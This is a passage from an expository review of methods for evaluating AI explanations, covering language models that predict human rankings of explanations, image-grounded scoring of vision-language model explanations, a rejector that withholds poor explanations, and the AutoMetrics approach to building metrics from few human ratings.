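φ is the outcome that matters for the purpose, such as a student's test score or the accuracy of a model that an engineer has tried to improve. The average is over a population of people and AI systems. One explanation ranks above another for purpose p if its M_p is higher. This solves a problem with eval_H, which allows an explanation only one value no matter what people want it for. It also makes the ranking mostly about usefulness, although two of the five purposes studied rely on people's stated intentions.

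Kenny and colleagues expect language models to get the order of explanations right more often than the exact scores. Write μ(e) for people's average result with explanation e, and μ(e) + b(e) for the language model's, where b(e) is the model's error. The model is certain to put two explanations in the same order as people if

|b(e₁) − b(e₂)| < |μ(e₁) − μ(e₂)|

In one of the human studies, people got 63.6% of test questions right after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. If a language model scores 20 points higher than people with both, it gets 83.6% and 81.4%, and the order stays the same. If it scores 23 points higher with causal explanations instead, it gets 84.4% with them, and the order reverses. The order can also stay the same when the differences between the model's scores and people's are unequal, as long as they favour the explanation that was better for people.

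The condition explains when the approach should work, but nobody can check it in advance because that requires the human results the language model is supposed to replace. It does suggest that a model is more likely to reproduce the human order of explanations when people's results differ more between them. Across 26 comparisons between explanations, the number of models that reproduced the human order tended to rise with the size of that difference, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

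This makes similar saliency methods hard to compare. In PASTA, the average rating on question 1 for ResNet50 was 3.28 for HiResCAM and 3.22 for Grad-CAM. A model is certain to put these two in the right order only if its errors for them differ by less than 0.06 points. FullGrad and LIME differ by 0.99 points on the same network, which leaves much more room for error.

### Five studies and 14 models

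Kenny and colleagues adapted five published human studies and ran them with 14 models. Nine were from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other five had downloadable weights. The table shows the human result that the models were supposed to reproduce and the average Spearman correlation over the models, with its 95% interval:

| Purpose | What the study compared | Human result | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
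| Teaching | 3 conditions | counterfactual > causal > no explanation | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) |
| Knowing when to rely on an AI | 3 conditions | similar examples > no AI > feature importance | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) |
| Persuading people to see a film | 6 conditions | average ratings from 3.94 to 5.25 | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) |
| Improving a model | 3 conditions | data and model information > data only > model only | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) |
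| Advice after a rejected loan | 200 plans | people prefer plans that need smaller changes | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) |
| All five, weighted equally | | | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.67) |

All 14 models had a positive overall correlation. GPT-5 mini had the highest at 0.88 and Gemma 3 27B the lowest at 0.31. Picking GPT-5 mini would be optimistic, because the top score among 14 models on five studies is partly due to luck. Newer or larger models weren't reliably better. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order perfectly for teaching and reliance but had a correlation of −0.50 for improving a model.

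Three of the studies have only three conditions, so a random order would match people's order one time in six. For teaching, eight of the 14 models got the order exactly right, compared with about two expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but the models learned from similar data and may share the same biases, so their results are not independent.

The intervals also leave out much of the uncertainty, because they come from resampling the language models' answers with the human result held fixed. In the teaching study, neighbouring conditions were only 2.2 and 2.4 points apart, so another group of people might well have ranked them differently. The loan study instead tests whether models give higher ratings to plans that need smaller changes, as people tended to. It doesn't compare the models' ratings with people's ratings of the same plans.

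For the teaching task, the researchers replaced the original study's blood alcohol formula, which the models had probably seen in training, with an invented problem that had five unnamed features. They reconstructed the loan and reliance tasks because the original materials were unavailable. They left a second reliance task, on classifying biographies, out of the main results because the models already did very well without help. They also dropped one measure of the size of loan changes after the fact. Both exclusions are defensible, but they make the summary figure of 0.65 somewhat too favourable.

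About 100 answers from a model were enough to recover 93.4% of the pairwise orders found in its full set of answers. This measures how quickly the model's own ranking becomes stable, but not how closely it matches people's rankings. Asking one model the same question 100 times also differs from asking 100 people, because repeated answers don't reproduce people's differences in expertise or attention.

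None of the five studies ranked heatmaps over images. In the reliance study, the "feature importance" condition was a LIME explanation given as numbers for features such as age and education. The main visual material was a data chart, used in the study on improving a model. The results therefore show that language models can often reproduce the ranking of quite different kinds of explanation described in text. They give little evidence on whether a multimodal model can tell a good Grad-CAM map from a bad one.

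PASTA would be convenient for testing whether a general multimodal model predicts people's ratings better than a small network trained on thousands of them. Researchers could show the model the photograph, the label and the overlay, ask it the raters' first question, and compare its answers with the ratings, using the same held-out explanations as the PASTA-score. They could also give the model a few rated examples first, since people's use of the scale is hard to guess.

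### Checking an explanation against the image

A language model can also check an explanation in steps rather than predict one overall rating. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believing without Seeing* for written explanations of a vision-language model's answers about images. They were concerned with users who can't see the image, such as blind people, and may believe a wrong answer because its explanation sounds convincing.

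The first score, visual fidelity, measures how accurately the explanation describes the image. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visible details, and a vision-language model answers them from the image. If an explanation of the prediction "husky" mentions pointed ears, grey fur and a collar, and the vision-language model confirms all but the collar, the score is 2/3.

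Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out other answers. The program hides the answer in the text and estimates how strongly the rest supports each option:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the answers

If the text supports "husky" with a probability of 0.9 and "wolf" with 0.6, the score is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. Multiplying this by a visual fidelity of 2/3 gives a combined score of 0.4.

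In a user study, participants who could not see the images judged whether the model's answers were correct. Showing them the combined score along with the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. This is better evidence that the score is useful than a correlation with approval would be. The score may help because it contradicts people's first impression of a fluent explanation.

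The scores were less reliable in some settings. On questions blind and low-vision people asked about their own photographs, GPT-4o's wrong answers had slightly higher combined scores than its right ones, though the difference was not significant. Neither score measures whether an explanation is faithful to the model. An explanation can describe the image accurately and rule out "wolf" even if the model chose "husky" for another reason. In most of the experiments, the model wrote its explanation only after answering.

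People who use automated judges have noticed that the scores need checking. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. Those in industry said that automated judges were almost always their default for open-ended text, because human ratings took too long. Participants also found it hard to tell what a score meant or whether it was right. As a practical compromise, one professor described having people rate a small part of the data and comparing their ratings with the automated ones.

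### Withholding poor explanations

A model of human judgement can also be used to decide whether to show an explanation. Stradiotti and colleagues built a rejector that gives each explanation a quality score φ and withholds both the explanation and the prediction if φ is below a threshold τ.

They suggest two ways to set τ. If staff can make 15% of the decisions themselves, τ can be the value that 15% of the explanations in a validation set fall below. Alternatively, τ can be set so that the share withheld matches the share of poor explanations in the training data. Both methods start from a target share to withhold, so φ only has to put explanations in the right order. Once τ is fixed, the share withheld will rise if new explanations are worse than the earlier ones and fall if they are better.

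The training labels set the standard of quality. In a study with real raters, the researchers called an explanation poor if its mean rating was below 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, this cut-off is 0.5, which corresponds to ε = 0.5 and is much looser than the 0.8 in the earlier examples. A different cut-off would change which explanations the rejector learns to withhold, whatever the value of τ.

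The study used a model that predicts whether a shot in football will score. Participants saw the players' positions, the predicted probability, and arrows showing how much each feature, such as the distance to the goal, raised or lowered that probability. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations and could also mark individual features whose importance seemed wrong. On average they marked 1.8 features in poor explanations and 0.7 in good ones.

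The researchers can use these marks to create more labelled examples from a small set of ratings. If people like an explanation overall but mark one feature as wrong, slightly changing that feature's importance shouldn't make them dislike the explanation. The researchers can therefore make copies with that change and give them the same label as the original. For poor explanations, they change the importance of the features that people did not mark.

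The rejector ranked a good explanation above a poor one 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A version of the PASTA-score did so 53% of the time, but the researchers had removed its image encoder to make it work on tables of data, so this is not a fair test of the original. Both figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers left out explanations that raters strongly disagreed on.

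The 64% success rate is far below the 94% that the same approach reached on the income data with simulated judgements. The simulated raters followed fixed rules about which features should matter, and such rules are much easier to learn than people's opinions. With real raters, the rejector would withhold many good explanations and let many poor ones through.

### Building a metric from about 80 labels

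PASTA needed 633,000 ratings, which few researchers can afford. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to build a metric from far fewer ratings. They tested it on text and code, not on saliency maps.

Their program starts with a description of the task and some human ratings. A language model proposes criteria and turns them into 17 candidate metrics, most of which ask a language model to judge one quality or follow a scoring guide. The program adds existing metrics from a collection of 48 and narrows the pool to the 30 that seem most relevant. It then uses partial least squares, a form of regression suited to many overlapping measures and few examples. This finds the weights w that maximize

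cov(Xw, y)²

where X contains the metrics' scores, y contains the human ratings, and w has length 1. The program keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits the regression again. It then removes any generated metric that turns out to have a negative weight, since a high score was supposed to mean better quality.

The table compares the result with simply asking the same language model, Qwen3-32B, to rate each item. The figures are Kendall correlations with people's judgements:

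| Task | Language model as judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code suggestions | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 |

AutoMetrics came first on every task, though some differences are within the margin of error. The correlations are modest. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.38 means the metric puts 69% of pairs in the same order as people, and 0.15 means 57%. With GPT-4o mini, a weaker language model, the correlation for travel plans was about zero.

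Performance stopped improving after about 80 ratings on the three tasks with enough data to test this. The method could not make use of more ratings, but this doesn't mean that 80 are enough for a good metric. With fewer ratings, the results varied a lot between runs because some metrics matched the ratings by chance.

Ryan and colleagues also optimized for one of their metrics, with better results than the RISE experiment. They learned the metric from an airline-booking assistant's successes and failures on 25 tasks, then revised the assistant's instructions to raise its score on the metric. On 25 other tasks, the assistant's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they optimized for actual success. The 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the improvement over 60% was statistically significant.

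The booking tasks had a correct outcome, so the researchers could check that a higher score meant a better assistant, but a saliency map of an ordinary network has no such check. Ryan and colleagues warn that, even with a check, metrics learned from a few sources can reflect quirks of the data, and they recommend that experts review the chosen metrics. They also found that metrics built with one language model worked less well when run with another, so researchers would need to rebuild a metric when they change models.

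For saliency maps, the candidate metrics could include max-sensitivity, sparseness and questions for a multimodal model, such as whether the map covers the animal's face. An expert could read the five chosen metrics and their weights, unlike the PASTA-score's embedding. If "covers the face" had a large weight, the expert would easily see that the combined metric rewards what people expect to see.
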